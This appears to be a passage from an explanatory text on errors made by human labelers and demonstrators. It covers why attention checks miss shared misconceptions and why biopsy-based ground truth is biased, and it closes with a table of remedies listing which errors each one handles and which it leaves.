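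Easy questions with known answers, such as the attention checks used by Peterson and colleagues, identify careless workers, but an attentive worker who shares a common misconception would pass all of them. To detect shared errors, the checks have to include items on which people might be confidently wrong, which makes them more expensive.

The truth may also be available only for a biased selection of cases. A radiologist's suspicion usually triggers a biopsy, so a cancer that every reader overlooks gets no biopsy until it is found some other way. Researchers who compare labels only with existing biopsies will miss these shared errors. A consensus of experts is easier to obtain, but the experts may share the labelers' bias. For tasks such as judging hate speech, there may be no outside truth to consult.

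Demonstrators are sometimes easier to check than labelers because a task may have a visible outcome, such as the robot's successes and failures that Chen and colleagues used. Checking the outcome tests whether the copied behavior works, and nobody has to know the right action at each step, but it takes robot time and can be unsafe outside a laboratory.

| Remedy | Error it handles | Error it leaves |
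|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question to one person | Slips she would not repeat | Persistent errors |
| Asking about nearby inputs | Persistent errors scattered among similar inputs | Errors that cover a whole region |
| A vote of several people | Independent slips and individual quirks | Mistakes that most people share |
| Letting the labeler decline | Guesses near her boundary | Confident errors, including a misplaced boundary |
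| Letting the learner decline | Near coin flips | Confident errors |
| Weighting or choosing people by skill | Uneven reliability | Mistakes that most people share |
| NAS | Isolated wrong labels that misdirect later questions | Consistent errors on similar inputs |
| Different random orders, mixed-in random items | Order effects and a distorted mix of cases | Drift that affects everyone |
| Random checks against an outside truth | Shared bias | Errors too rare for the sample, or where no truth is available |
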